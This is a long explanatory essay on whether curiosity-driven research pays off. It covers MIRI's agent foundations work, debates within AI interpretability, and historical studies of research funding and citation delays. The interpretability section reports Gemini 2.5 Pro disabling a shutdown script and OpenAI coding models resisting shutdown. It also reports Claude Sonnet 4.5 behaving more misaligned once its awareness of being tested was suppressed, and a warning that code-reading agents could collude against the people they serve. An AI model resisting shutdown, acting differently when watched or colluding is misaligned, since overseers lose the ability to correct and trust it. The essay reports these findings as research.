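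For example, suppose the reasoner prices the claim "this digit is a 7" at 50 cents for every digit of π. A trader who sells one share for each digit receives 50 cents per share and pays out $1 on about a tenth of them, for an average profit of 40 cents per share. After a thousand digits the trader is about $400 ahead, and the profit keeps growing. A logical inductor must therefore eventually price these claims at about 10 cents, unless there is some quick way to predict the digits.

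Garrabrant and colleagues found an algorithm that meets this definition. It pools more and more possible traders into one imaginary firm and each day searches for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing. They proved that a logical inductor also learns many patterns in mathematics long before it could prove each case, and forms accurate beliefs about its own beliefs without running into paradox. But they called their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm wastes computing power, and its guarantees hold only in the long run.

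### A case for puzzles without direct lines

MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities*, which closed Demski and Garrabrant's original series in 2018, explains why people worried about AI should study such problems. The two thought people were using the wrong basic concepts of agency, because those concepts break down once the agent is part of its world. Developers who built powerful systems with these concepts would be in a bad position, and they probably wouldn't clear up their confusion along the way, since evolution produced human brains without understanding anything. In most cases, Demski and Garrabrant weren't trying to draw "direct lines" from a research problem to a particular failure, and they did not expect a future AI to cause harm by being "too Bayesian".

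Demski and Garrabrant also defended curiosity as a working habit. They argued that someone who looks only for practical impact is tempted to rely on shaky assumptions to reach a conclusion, while a curious person goes back to whatever still seems confusing.

This is still an impact story, but a very general one: better concepts help developers understand what they are building. It might satisfy a funder who wanted one plausible sentence. It would do badly under the MATS marking scheme because it doesn't explain how a particular danger would arise or how the research would reduce it. Demski and Garrabrant could tell when they had solved a puzzle, but they couldn't tell how many they would need to solve to make anyone safer.

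### MIRI's change of course

In 2017 MIRI put most of its effort into a different, largely secret programme to find new foundations for AI that would make it easier to align than systems trained in the usual way. In *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the programme had "largely failed". He didn't know whether the team had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. But the work was going too slowly given how soon advanced AI might arrive, and he thought a field with a deadline should drop slow work and try something else.

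The programme that failed had a practical goal and something close to an impact story, so its failure does not show that agent foundations failed. MIRI kept its agent foundations researchers on for several more years.

MIRI moved away from agent foundations research in 2024. In January, its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* made policy and public communication the priorities. It conceded that the field had made little technical progress relative to what was needed, "including at MIRI". In a poll, most of MIRI's researchers had said they expected AI with general human-level ability within ten years. In June, MIRI (2024) announced that the agent foundations team would leave. MIRI's leaders praised the team's "stellar work" but had become increasingly doubtful that it would yield significant results "within the relevant timeframes". By December, MIRI (2024) had concluded that progress was "far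 too slow" to prevent disaster without an international effort by governments to suspend frontier AI research.

Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of work for over a month and that the decision about leaving had taken up much of his research time that year. He was asking the public for small donations. MIRI's theorists had depended on a single institution, much as Karikó had depended on a few colleagues who kept finding her a place.

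MIRI's leaders concluded that the theory would come too late, not that it was false or pointless. That conclusion depends on their timelines as much as on the research. A reader of MIRI's June 2024 newsletter asked why an organisation that wanted a pause in AI development would stop hosting the kind of research a pause is meant to allow. MIRI had said in January that it would keep funding some alignment research, but the objection is good because someone has to use the extra time to do that research.

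Another reader replied to the January update that conceptual progress can come suddenly. By this reader's count, perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried original ideas for solving alignment, and many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists had spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein showed they didn't need it. The small number of attempts is a good reason not to call the approach hopeless. Einstein's example is a weaker reason, because a funder can't tell in advance which confused field is close to a similar breakthrough.

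### What the theory has led to

In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a critic asked which of the institute's projects had succeeded and how it could tell. An employee, speaking personally, called the agent foundations team a "slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. The employee also said that an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had produced "(essentially) nothing". Admitting that failure makes the praise more believable, but it still comes from a MIRI employee.

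Better evidence comes from outside. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) sets out a mathematical theory of agents that predict their own actions as well as how the world will behave. It takes embedded agency from Demski and Garrabrant. Most of the researchers are at Google, and one of them is Hutter, whose AIXI Demski and Garrabrant had contrasted with Emmy, their example of an embedded agent.

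Two agents that try to predict each other face an endless regress, since each prediction depends on the other. In 2015, Benya Fallenstein, then at MIRI, and colleagues published the reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult it, and answers at random where any definite answer would contradict itself. Meulemans and colleagues at Google, who call the oracle a "landmark" construction, used it to escape the regress and show that idealised agents can predict each other consistently.

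Löb's theorem, which makes the program choosing between $5 and $10 fail, can also help programs cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, explains a 2014 result by a group that included several people at MIRI. A program called FairBot reads its opponent's code and cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. If there were a proof that two FairBots cooperate, each would find it and cooperate, so the statement would be true. Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists, so they do cooperate. If the proof system is sound, no opponent can betray FairBot while FairBot cooperates.

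Other researchers have since checked this kind of cooperation by computer. Levine, who is recruiting mathematicians to work on AI safety, thinks such cooperation could matter as AI agents start to do business with one another. He suggests that logical induction could help an agent estimate what an unfamiliar program will do. He warns that agents able to read each other's code could also collude against the people they work for.

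Mathematicians still use the work after ten years, which is not true of most curiosity-driven projects, but these uses are all theoretical. Neither Levine nor the Google team reports that a developer has used logical induction, reflective oracles or FairBot to make a real AI system safer.

### Why Google DeepMind's team gave up on full reverse-engineering

Interpretability researchers can test an idea on a real network the same afternoon, which MIRI's theorists mostly could not do. Google DeepMind's interpretability team once aimed to reverse-engineer networks almost completely, much as a programmer might try to recover the source code of a finished program. In December 2025 the team explained why it had spent the past year turning away from this goal. It was disappointed with the progress that it and others had made, and most existing techniques struggled with the behaviour that now mattered,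 such as long chains of thought and models acting as agents. Models had also become capable enough for researchers to study some worrying behaviour directly.

The team's experience with sparse autoencoders, the tool that safety researchers had adapted from the study of vision, strongly influenced its pivot. The team worked on them for most of 2024. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, the team's leader, recalls that they spent the first half of that year trying to improve how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild a model's internal activity. He doesn't think he learned much from this. Perfect accuracy would have been wonderful, but nobody could say what a somewhat smaller error was good for.

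The team learned more once it tried the tool on practical tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built from an autoencoder's readable components would handle unfamiliar data better, which turned out to be largely false. The tool also did poorly at removing chosen knowledge from a model. In general, simpler methods worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. Autoencoders did well at suggesting hypotheses when researchers didn't know what to look for, as when OpenAI's researchers found the "toxic persona". The team concluded that the tool was useful but didn't justify the effort the field was putting into it.

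The Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit supports the same conclusion. Measured misalignment rose from 0% to about 8% when Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. Nanda says the researchers recorded the model's internal activity on one prompt about being in a test and another about talking to a real user, then subtracted the second recording from the first. If the activity were just two numbers, say (5, 2) on the first prompt and (1, 2) on the second, the difference would be (4, 0), and the researchers would subtract some multiple of it from the model's activity while it worked. Sparse autoencoders did no better, although people had hoped they would find cleaner patterns for this purpose.

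Nanda concludes that years of ambitious reverse-engineering contributed nothing to this result. That is a little harsh, since the method works only because networks represent many concepts as directions in their activity, a fact that researchers had to discover. This kind of steering is also, as Levine puts it, "often brittle and unreliable".

The team now starts with the method that takes the least effort. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems when it received a warning that it would be shut down before finishing. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read its chain of thought and found that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, later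 found that some OpenAI coding models occasionally resisted even with such an instruction, so confusion may not explain every case. Google DeepMind considers distinguishing real misalignment from a misunderstanding one of the main ways interpretability could help.

### Rules for following curiosity

The team still allows projects that begin with curiosity, but adds some rules:

1. Start somewhere that looks useful from several points of view. Nanda's example is reading what Gemini 3 wrote during its training, where his team found a lot of strange behaviour. Tiny models and artificial examples need a stronger justification.
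2. Set the two-week limit in advance, and stop every few days to ask what the big idea is.
3. When the time is up, look for a proxy task that the discovery helps with. The researcher may choose the task afterwards to suit what turned up.
4. If no task can be found after a real effort, extend the time once at most. Then try another approach to the problem, or another problem.

Betley's discovery of emergent misalignment would have easily passed this test. It began with a stray question to a capable model, and within days he could have named a task, such as stopping the effect without changing the training data. Mojica's research on repeats would have failed, because he needed about ten years and bigger databases. The team allows more time for research that is slow by nature, such as designing new kinds of model.

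The team concedes that such rules might favour quick wins over breakthroughs. Its members disagree about how much undirected work to do, and they want some fraction of the field to do it. However, they think too many interpretability researchers already choose it because they enjoy it, so the next person to join should probably do something more practical. They also point out that a researcher can work on a hard problem for years while giving each approach two weeks.

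That reply depends on how many people are doing each kind of work, which the team admits it finds hard to judge. If many others followed the team's advice, it would stop being right.

### Gao's case for full understanding

Later that month Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares practical methods to debugging a program by making it print messages. Each message gives a small and possibly misleading clue, whereas a debugger shows the programmer several wrong assumptions at once. He also expects future AI to differ greatly from today's, and argues that someone who knows why an alignment method works is more likely to know when it will stop working.

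Gao thinks open-ended exploration produces a disproportionate share of breakthroughs, but that a field also needs measurements, and he argues that his field has them. In 2022 researchers traced how a small language model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Their explanation involved over two dozen attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the explanation involved more than 1,500 channels. Gao's group trained models in which most connections are zero, and can now explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. To test an explanation, they set the activity of every other part of the network to its average and check that the behaviour still occurs.

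The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because Gao's group built its models to be easy to read, while the 2022 team used an existing one. Gao thinks the approach could lead to a fully understandable version of GPT-1, the first model in OpenAI's GPT series, from 2018. He reports that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests anyone has thought of. Researchers therefore use weaker tests, and have little incentive to adopt stricter ones that would make their results look worse.

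Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that full understanding is probably impossible, because a model absorbs more detail about the world than any person can hold. Gao might settle for a person who could answer any particular question about the model, given time. But to be certain of an answer, that person would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere else in the network. Gao might then settle for answers that are merely well supported. Shah used to be more hopeful about this, but when researchers disable one part of a network, other parts often compensate, so the disabled part looks less important than it was. He also says that a researcher who settles for well-supported answers is in effect doing practical interpretability.

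Shah nevertheless likes most of the research Gao recommends, and thinks much of it is more likely to apply to very different future systems. The two disagree more about the goal than about what people should work on next.

Another commenter made a possibly better argument for ambition. If developers use an interpretability tool to decide which models to keep, they favour models whose problems the tool happens to miss, and it gradually stops working. Deeper understanding might let them fix the cause of a problem instead. The commenter thought a "promising" direction should mean one that could produce results in ten years, perhaps with a lot of help from AI.

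The Stanford linguist Christopher Potts also wants the field to stay creative and chaotic. In August 2025, he wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) that he still had no success story in AI safety to point to. When GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, OpenAI had, as far as the public knew, found and fixed the problem without looking inside the model. The Sonnet 4.5 audit, which came soon after his paper, is closer to what he wanted. Potts encourages his colleagues by listing fields that people once thought irrelevant, including number theory before modern encryption. That precedent is awkward for researchers who hope to help within a few years, because Fermat's theorem went unused in encryption for more than three centuries.

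### Lindsey's way of working

Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did the Sonnet 4.5 work, takes a position between these two. According to Google DeepMind, Lindsey's team starts from an interesting question, such as what a chatbot's "assistant" character really is, or from some odd behaviour. They try every tool they have until they understand it. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the research, and he is wary of focusing on them too much.

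Google DeepMind's researchers consider Lindsey's team unusually successful at exploration and agree that it has good reasons to relax their rules, but they doubt that many of their readers do. Yet the best example of their approach, the Sonnet 4.5 audit, came from Lindsey, who doesn't quite follow it. The audit began with curiosity, and his team had an important use for the answer only because they worked at the company that was about to release the model.

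### Results in 2026

Both approaches produced useful work in 2026, and both ran into limits. On the practical side, Anthropic's tool for putting a model's internal activity into words helped with the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay from the same year, objects that nobody can trace a description to the part of the activity that led to it, and that the tool may report thoughts the model never had. The author fears that researchers who judge their work by practical results will keep whatever scores well and lose the understanding. The risk of false descriptions is real, though auditors can treat a description as a lead and look for other evidence.

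Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about what is happening inside another model, have a similar purpose. Jan Bauer, Adam Karvonen, Nanda and colleagues built better ones and released a set of tests for them. In August, Fornasiere and colleagues reported that oracles do much worse without a safe model to build them from. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) notes that Fornasiere's team wants future studies to test oracles built from the model under suspicion, which may be all that a real auditor has. The team examined a worst case, and an oracle built from an early version of a model might still be able to check a later one. The reliance on a safe model was a serious weakness in a proxy task, and other researchers found it quickly because they had a task to criticise.

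In the more ambitious research, Cammarata has made an image network's neurons easier to interpret. This is encouraging, but explaining each neuron does not yet explain the whole network. *AlgZoo*, published in January, offers researchers a collection of uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters each. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, is more than a hundred million times larger.

### Feedback about truth and feedback about usefulness

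MIRI's theorists could tell whether their results were true by checking the proofs, but they had almost no feedback on whether those results brought safe AI any closer. For most of the 2010s, there were no capable AI agents on which to try the ideas. MIRI's leaders were left comparing the pace of the research with their forecasts of AI, and from that they could hardly tell whether a theorist was two years from a breakthrough or getting nowhere.

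Having a metric to improve is also not enough, as Google DeepMind's researchers found with their autoencoders in early 2024. They learned whether the autoencoders were useful only by comparing them with a simpler method on a specific task.

Lindsey's record suggests that researchers don't need to have such a job in mind at the start, as long as they can test their hunches quickly and must eventually show that what they found is real. But his team works on some of the most capable models, and nobody has published a list of its dead ends. The same methods might work much less well for a newcomer studying a small model alone.

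A funder could therefore ask researchers how they would find out if their work was failing, instead of asking for an impact story. Interpretability researchers can usually answer that. It has been harder in agent foundations, but it is becoming easier now that capable AI agents exist. For instance, someone could let pairs of agents read each other's instructions and see whether they cooperate more. If they didn't, the theorem about FairBot would still be true, but there would be reason to doubt that it describes the agents people are building.

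## What turns up when failures are counted as well as successes

RSA, CRISPR and the mRNA vaccines are famous because they worked, so they cannot show how often similar research works. Suppose funders pay for 1,000 curiosity-driven projects, of which 20 lead to something important, and 100 goal-directed projects, of which 5 do. The goal-directed projects succeed more often, 5% of the time against 2%, but a historian who studies only the 25 successes will find that 80% of them were curiosity-driven. To compare the success rates, the historian would also have to count the 1,075 projects that led to nothing important.

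Since the 1960s, people have tried two ways to improve on histories of famous successes. Some traced all the research behind a set of useful products. This kept them from picking only the most striking discoveries, but it still left out research that nobody used. Others started from a list of grants and traced what came of each one.

### Project Hindsight and TRACES

In 1965 the US Department of Defense set out to measure how much recent research had contributed to its weapons. Teams of scientists and engineers searched 20 systems, including the Polaris missile, a torpedo and a transport aircraft, for science or technology that an older system with the same job had lacked. They traced each piece back to the people who had the idea and first tested it. *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) lists 710 of these steps, or "events".

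In the winter of 1957–58, William Guier and George Weiffenbach of Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory worked out how to calculate a satellite's whole orbit from the shift in its radio signal's frequency during a single pass. They had begun by listening to Sputnik, the first satellite, out of curiosity. But their laboratory worked for the Navy, which soon used the idea for navigation, so it is hard to say whether this was undirected research.

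*Project Hindsight* (Sherwin and Isenson, 1967) reported that nearly 95% of the 710 events began with a recognised defence need, and that only 0.3%, or about two events, came from undirected science.

The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's basic research, sponsored its own study. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) traced the history of five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, the video tape recorder, magnetic materials called ferrites, and a chemical technique called matrix isolation. About 70% of the events it identified came from research with no practical mission, and this research was most common 20 to 30 years before the innovation.

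Much of the disagreement comes from when each study started and stopped counting. Hindsight's teams ignored everything before 1945 and everything the older weapon already used, so Newton's laws could never be counted. They also kept counting while engineers developed the weapon, and for the Minuteman II missile, about 60% of the events came after development had started. TRACES went back to the 1850s and stopped at the innovation, which left out later engineering. If research without a mission peaks 20 to 30 years before an innovation, a window of about 20 years will miss much of it.

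RSA shows how much such counts depend on the starting date. A trace of its origins that started in 1945 would include Diffie and Hellman's paper and Solovay and Strassen's test for primes. Starting in 1850 would add the proof of the prime number theorem but still miss the work of Euler and Fermat.

Each result suited the agency behind it, although Hindsight's conclusions were more careful than its headline figure suggests. Sherwin and Isenson wrote that they did not question the value of undirected science over 50 years or more, and that it mostly reaches engineers through textbooks, handbooks and university courses. The final report adds that people who knew no wave mechanics would hardly have invented the transistor. The transistor also shows the weakness of counting events, since it adds no more to the total than a minor improvement to a fuse.

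Hindsight's 0.3% is the share of useful events that came from undirected science. Even a perfect trace of those events would not show what share of undirected projects proved useful, because that calculation requires the total number of undirected projects.

Two of Hindsight's less famous findings bear more directly on impact stories. Whether research was used seemed to depend more on the scientist knowing which engineers needed it, and the engineers knowing who was working on the problem, than on the scientist having a specific application in mind, which was not enough to predict use. The project also looked at a sample of important contributions from outside the recognised experts. In these cases the scientist's peers had disagreed about the approach, and the scientist had left the group and found new funding. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering concluded that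 every field needs several sources of funding.

### Comroe and Dripps

Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps, two American medical researchers, worried that policymakers would apply Hindsight's lesson to medicine. President Johnson had already said in 1966 that a great deal of basic research had been done and it was time "to zero in on the targets". Grant, Green and Mason (2003), in *From Bedside to Bench*, describe how Comroe and Dripps set about their reply, which they published in 1976:

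1. They asked physicians to list the most important recent advances in heart and lung medicine. Specialists then voted for a top ten, which included open-heart surgery and drugs for high blood pressure.
2. With help from 144 consultants, they identified 137 bodies of knowledge that these advances had required. For open-heart surgery, these included blood typing, anticoagulants and the survival of organs at low temperatures.
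3. They examined about 4,000 papers and chose 529 as essential.
4. They classified each essential paper by whether it was basic research and whether it was clinically oriented.

Comroe and Dripps found that 62% of the essential papers reported basic research and that 41% were not clinically oriented. They called a paper basic if its authors tried to find the mechanism behind an effect, whatever their reason for wanting to know, and clinically oriented if its authors mentioned an interest in a disease anywhere except in closing speculation. Since only 41% were not clinically oriented, at least 21% of the papers must have been both. Advocates of basic research usually quote the 62%, but the 41% is the relevant figure for Flexner's argument, which is about motive. The other 59% of papers came from people who had a disease at least partly in mind.

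Comroe and Dripps's paper was still the only study of its kind 25 years later, according to Mason, Green and Grant's *Factors that lead to advances in neonatal intensive care* (2001). By then funders were often citing it, as Times Higher Education's *Key basic research study proves fatally ambiguous* (2003) reports. Mason, Green and Grant tried to repeat the study for the intensive care of newborn babies. They surveyed British doctors, nurses and other specialists, who ranked mechanical ventilation as the top advance, followed by replacement surfactant (a substance that keeps the lungs' air sacs from collapsing) and steroids for women about to give birth too early.

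Grant and colleagues got stuck at the second step because they could find no sensible limit to what counts as essential knowledge. For example, doctors had known about the steroids for some time but adopted them widely only after researchers combined the results of several trials. The statistical method for combining trials was therefore essential too, and so was whatever that method depended on. Grant's team also found no systematic way to choose the key papers, and concluded that the original study was not "repeatable, reliable or valid".

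They then tried a more mechanical method. They collected recent papers on five advances, listed every paper those cited, kept the most-cited 5%, and repeated the process until they had four generations of papers, going back about 17 years. Between 2% and 21% of the research was basic, depending on the advance.

| Study | What it traced | How far back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Hindsight | 20 military systems | To 1945 | 0.3% of events from undirected science |
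| TRACES | 5 innovations | To the 1850s | About 70% of events from research without a mission |
| Comroe and Dripps | 10 advances in heart and lung medicine | As far as they judged necessary | 62% of key papers basic, 41% not clinically oriented |
| Grant and colleagues | 5 advances in newborn care | About 17 years | 2% to 21% of papers basic |

The two studies with short windows found little basic research, and the two with longer windows found a lot. The studies also differ in subject and in how they define basic research, so the window may not explain the whole difference. Grant and colleagues warn against reading too much into their figures, and their method probably favours clinical papers, because clinical papers are likely to cite each other. Still, quoting one of these percentages without its window leaves out much of what produced it.

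### Following grants forward

*The applied value of public investments in biomedical research* (Li, Azoulay and Sampat, 2017) started with almost every grant that the US medical research agency NIH awarded between 1980 and 2007, 365,380 in all, and looked for patents that built on each one. Inventors must report patents on anything they made with NIH money, and 8.4% of grants led to such a patent. Patents also cite scientific papers, and 31% of grants produced a paper that a private-sector patent later cited. At least 60% of grants therefore had neither kind of link. Only 5% produced a paper cited in a patent on a marketed drug.

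The researchers then compared basic and applied grants in several ways. Private-sector patents cited research from 35% of the grants that mentioned a disease and 30% of those that did not. Grants for research involving patients did no better than others. Grants for work that NIH had requested on a particular problem led to about as many patents as grants for subjects scientists had proposed themselves, and to slightly more approved drugs. Research on simple organisms such as bacteria did almost as well as research on more complex ones.

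This counts against the view that basic research is a luxury, but it doesn't support Flexner's stronger claim that people who ignore practical use produce more useful results. If he were right, grants without a disease in view should have done better than the others. Li and colleagues found little sign of this, although grants not aimed at a disease or at patients kept contributing to drug patents for longer.

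The near-tie also doesn't show that a practical aim is useless as a guide. NIH's reviewers had already approved all these grants. If they demanded better science from applicants whose work didn't target a disease, the two groups would end up about equally productive even if a practical aim was an advantage. The study also leaves out rejected applications, such as Karikó's in the 1990s, so the only failures it counts are those of funded research.

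Patents are an imperfect measure of usefulness. Applicants sometimes cite papers for legal reasons rather than because they learned anything from them. A patent on a drug that saves thousands of lives counts the same as one that nobody uses. Counting patents also misses the scientists trained by a grant and papers that influenced a patent only through other papers. Some useful findings, such as the combined analysis of steroid trials or the discovery of emergent misalignment, leave little to patent.

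Comparing grants also cannot show that the money caused the patents, because NIH may put more money into fields that companies were about to enter anyway. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015) used NIH's funding rules to get around this problem. Panels of scientists rank the applications in their own subject, such as cell signalling. Each NIH institute, such as the one for cancer, then funds its applications in rank order until its money runs out. An application that just makes the top 15% of its panel's rankings is therefore funded at an institute that can afford the top 18%, but not at one that can afford only the top 12%. As a result, some fields get more money than others for reasons that have little to do with the quality of their science.

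The researchers used these accidents to estimate that an extra $10 million in NIH funding leads companies to take out about 2.3 more patents. By a rough estimate, those patents raise the companies' market value by up to $34.7 million. The calculation includes the grants that produced nothing, so it gives some support to Flexner's view that successes can pay for a lot of waste. But it covers all of NIH's research, practical as well as curiosity-driven.

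More of the extra patents were outside the funded disease area than in it. Funding of $10 million produced an estimated 1.20 patents in the same area and 1.89 in others, though these figures were estimated separately and do not add up to the total. For example, the cancer institute might fund a study of how cells divide in frog embryos, which could also help people who study ageing or tissue regrowth.

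However, Azoulay and colleagues assigned each patent to the area of the institute that had funded most of the research the patent cited. A cancer drug whose patent cites mostly general biology could therefore count as a patent in another area. And NIH has 27 institutes and centres, so if a grant's area didn't help predict where its results would be useful, far fewer than two-fifths of the patents would have been in the same area as the grant.

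### Results outside the grant's categories

Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpectedness in medical research*, asked a similar question about scientific papers. NIH labels each grant with categories such as diseases or kinds of research, and the average grant has about six. The researchers trained a program on grant summaries to assign the same labels to papers, then applied it to the papers from 90,962 grants that began between 2008 and 2016. A paper could come from several grants, so they had 1.25 million grant-paper pairs to compare.

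In 70% of the pairs, the paper had at least one category that the grant lacked. Some categories are nearly the same, such as "tobacco" and "tobacco smoke and health", so the team merged similar ones into 32 groups, which reduced the figure to 58%. Allowing for the program's mistakes reduced it to 55%. Two experts sorted 38 pairs by hand. They agreed with the program on 18 of the 19 pairs it had marked as unexpected, and judged 4 of the other 19 to be unexpected too.

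These percentages are less dramatic than they sound, because a paper with five of the grant's categories and one new one counts as unexpected. Only 13% of papers shared no categories with their grant, or 11% after merging. Aslan and colleagues point out that a new category may not have been a surprise. A scientist who wins a grant to study diabetes and publishes a paper on diabetes and kidney disease may have planned it from the start. And a real surprise may leave the categories unchanged, as when a drug trial for one disease shows that the drug makes that disease worse.

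Disease-oriented grants strayed slightly less than others, as Flexner would have predicted. But grants that answered an NIH request for work on a particular problem strayed about four percentage points more. The results hardly changed when the team looked only at the most-cited 1% of papers. If breakthroughs mostly came from researchers who strayed from their plans, those papers should have strayed further than the rest.

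### What a stated aim predicts

On one reading, these studies show that funders learn little from a project's stated aim. A funder who wanted to fight one disease and counted only patents in that area would miss more than half the benefit. Naming a disease in a grant's summary raised the chance of a useful paper by only five percentage points. If aims predict so little, ranking projects by them seems unwise.

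On the other reading, the studies show that asking for aims does little harm. NIH applicants have to set out specific aims before they are funded, and their research still helped with other diseases. Flexner thought that scientists who had use in mind would discover less. There is little sign of this in over a million comparisons, but the researchers had no comparison group of similar scientists without stated aims, so they couldn't tell whether such a group would have produced more surprises.

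The two readings are compatible. Together they support asking researchers for impact stories, but not ranking projects by them.

But an NIH applicant's aims are mostly things to test or measure, while an impact story explains how the answers would lead to a benefit. A disease category is even cruder, because it groups together applicants who had worked out every step to a treatment and applicants who mentioned cancer because the cancer institute had money. None of these studies graded applicants' explanations and checked whether the better ones led to more useful work, so the claim that impact stories predict poorly remains largely untested. A funder with old applications on file could test it by asking people who don't know the outcomes to grade the stories, then following up both the funded and the unfunded projects.

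### Reviewers and risk

Scientists often complain that reviewers punish risky research. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, checked this for 103,164 rounds of NIH funding between 1980 and 2015. At the end of each round, a scientist could compete for another. They measured risk in four ways and compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth, after allowing for differences between scientists, institutions and grants:

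| Sign of risk | Drop in the renewal rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Very good or very bad results | 9.5 |
| Findings that disrupted earlier work rather than building on it | 11.1 |
| A change of direction from the scientist's earlier research | 6.9 |
| A subject far from what others in the field were studying | 4.0 |

The 11.1-point drop means that scientists with the most disruptive grants were about a quarter less likely to win a renewal. The drop was larger for newer scientists and in newer areas of research. Grants for more novel work, however, were renewed more often.

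Some penalty for risk may be sensible, since reviewers who turn down a risky project are often right that it will fail, and public funders have to show politicians steady progress. But Azoulay and Greenblatt think the penalty may be too large, partly because the risky grants that won renewal produced papers that patents cited more often. This suggests that reviewers held risky work to a higher standard, though it doesn't show that the projects they rejected would have done as well.

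Reviewers of a renewal already know how the first round turned out, so the study does not directly test how they judge a new plan. It also leaves out everyone who never won a first grant, or who proposed something safer to improve their chances. This last group may be large. In a survey of scientists supported by Fast Grants, a quick-decision pandemic funding programme, 78% said they would change their research significantly if funders' demands did not constrain them. Many wanted to be more ambitious or take up new subjects. These answers support the third step of Flexner's argument, that funders' demands discourage research people would otherwise do, but not the fourth, that the lost research would have been worth more than what replaced it.

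A 2011 comparison found that scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which backs people rather than particular projects, took more risks than those with ordinary NIH grants. This is some evidence that how scientists are funded matters, but a funder would have to change more than its application form to copy the institute's approach. Reviewers can penalise risk even when the applicant has a good impact story, as Karikó's reviewers did.

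## How long useful research waits to be used

Project Hindsight and TRACES reached different conclusions about undirected research partly because TRACES covered a much longer period. Which period is fairer depends on how long research usually takes to be used. Researchers have tried to measure this delay by recording when other scientists begin to cite a paper and when patents do.

### Sleeping beauties

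A sleeping beauty is a paper that scientists hardly cite for years and then cite heavily. Anthony van Raan, who studies publication statistics, introduced the name in 2004. Eugene Garfield, who created a leading index of scientific citations, had described the pattern in a 1980 paper. *Forsaking your own* (2025) reports that scientists were slow to notice Garfield's paper too.

Early studies depended on arbitrary choices about how long a paper had to sleep and how many citations counted as waking up. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, replaced these choices with a "beauty coefficient", B. They draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year, then measure how far the paper fell below that line:

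B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ)

Here cₜ is the number of citations in year t and ℓₜ is the height of the line. The sum runs from the year of publication to the peak. Each gap is divided by that year's citations, or by 1 if there were none, so early citations lower the score.

Suppose a paper gets one citation a year in years 0 to 9 and 21 in year 10. The line rises from 1 to 21, or by two citations a year, so the paper is 2 below it in year 1, 4 below in year 2, and so on, up to 18 below in year 9. Each gap is divided by that year's citation count, here 1, and the results add up to a score of 90. A paper whose citations rose steadily along the line would score 0. A paper with two citations in each quiet year and 22 at the peak would have the same gaps, but each would be divided by 2, for a score of 45.

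Ke and colleagues calculated B for 22.4 million papers published over more than a century. The top 1% scored at least 33, and the top 1,000 at least 318. The imaginary paper would easily make the top 1% with a total of 31 citations, so a high score shows that attention came late, not that the paper was important.

Citations to the 15 highest-scoring papers took between 46 and 101 years to rise sharply, with a median of 67. Herbert Freundlich's 1906 paper on how dissolved substances stick to surfaces ranked first, and its citations rose sharply in 2002. A 1958 paper on how to make graphite oxide ranked second. Physicists isolated graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, in 2004, and chemists who wanted to make it in quantity went back to the 1958 method. These are the most extreme cases among millions, so we can infer little from them about a typical wait.

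Physics, chemistry and mathematics supplied many of the top 0.1% of papers, as did journals that cover all of science, such as *Nature*. This ranking shows each field's share of the sleeping beauties, so a large field could rank near the top even if its papers were no more likely than other papers to be sleeping beauties.

Long-neglected papers are often discovered by researchers in a different field. For about 80% of the top 1,000 papers, at least three-quarters of the citations came from outside the paper's own discipline. Wayne Zachary's 1977 study of friendships in a karate club went almost unnoticed for about 30 years. It became famous after Michelle Girvan and Mark Newman used his data to test a way of finding groups within networks.

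### Rare or common?

Researchers disagree about how unusual such delays are. Van Raan's thresholds picked out about 0.01% of papers, according to Works in Progress' *Waking up science's sleeping beauties*. Garfield and Wolfgang Glänzel searched 450,000 articles indexed in 1980 for papers with few citations in their first five years and many in the next 15. In The Scientist's *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, they concluded that real examples are rare. Ke and colleagues call sleeping beauties "far from exceptional", because there is no gap between the scores of ordinary papers and extreme ones. Both can be right, because extreme scores can be rare even without such a gap.

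*Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) estimates that a paper with few or no citations in its first five years has about a one in a thousand chance of becoming a sleeping beauty. For a funder, neglect is therefore very weak evidence of hidden value, even though some valuable papers, such as Karikó and Weissman's 2005 paper, were neglected at first.

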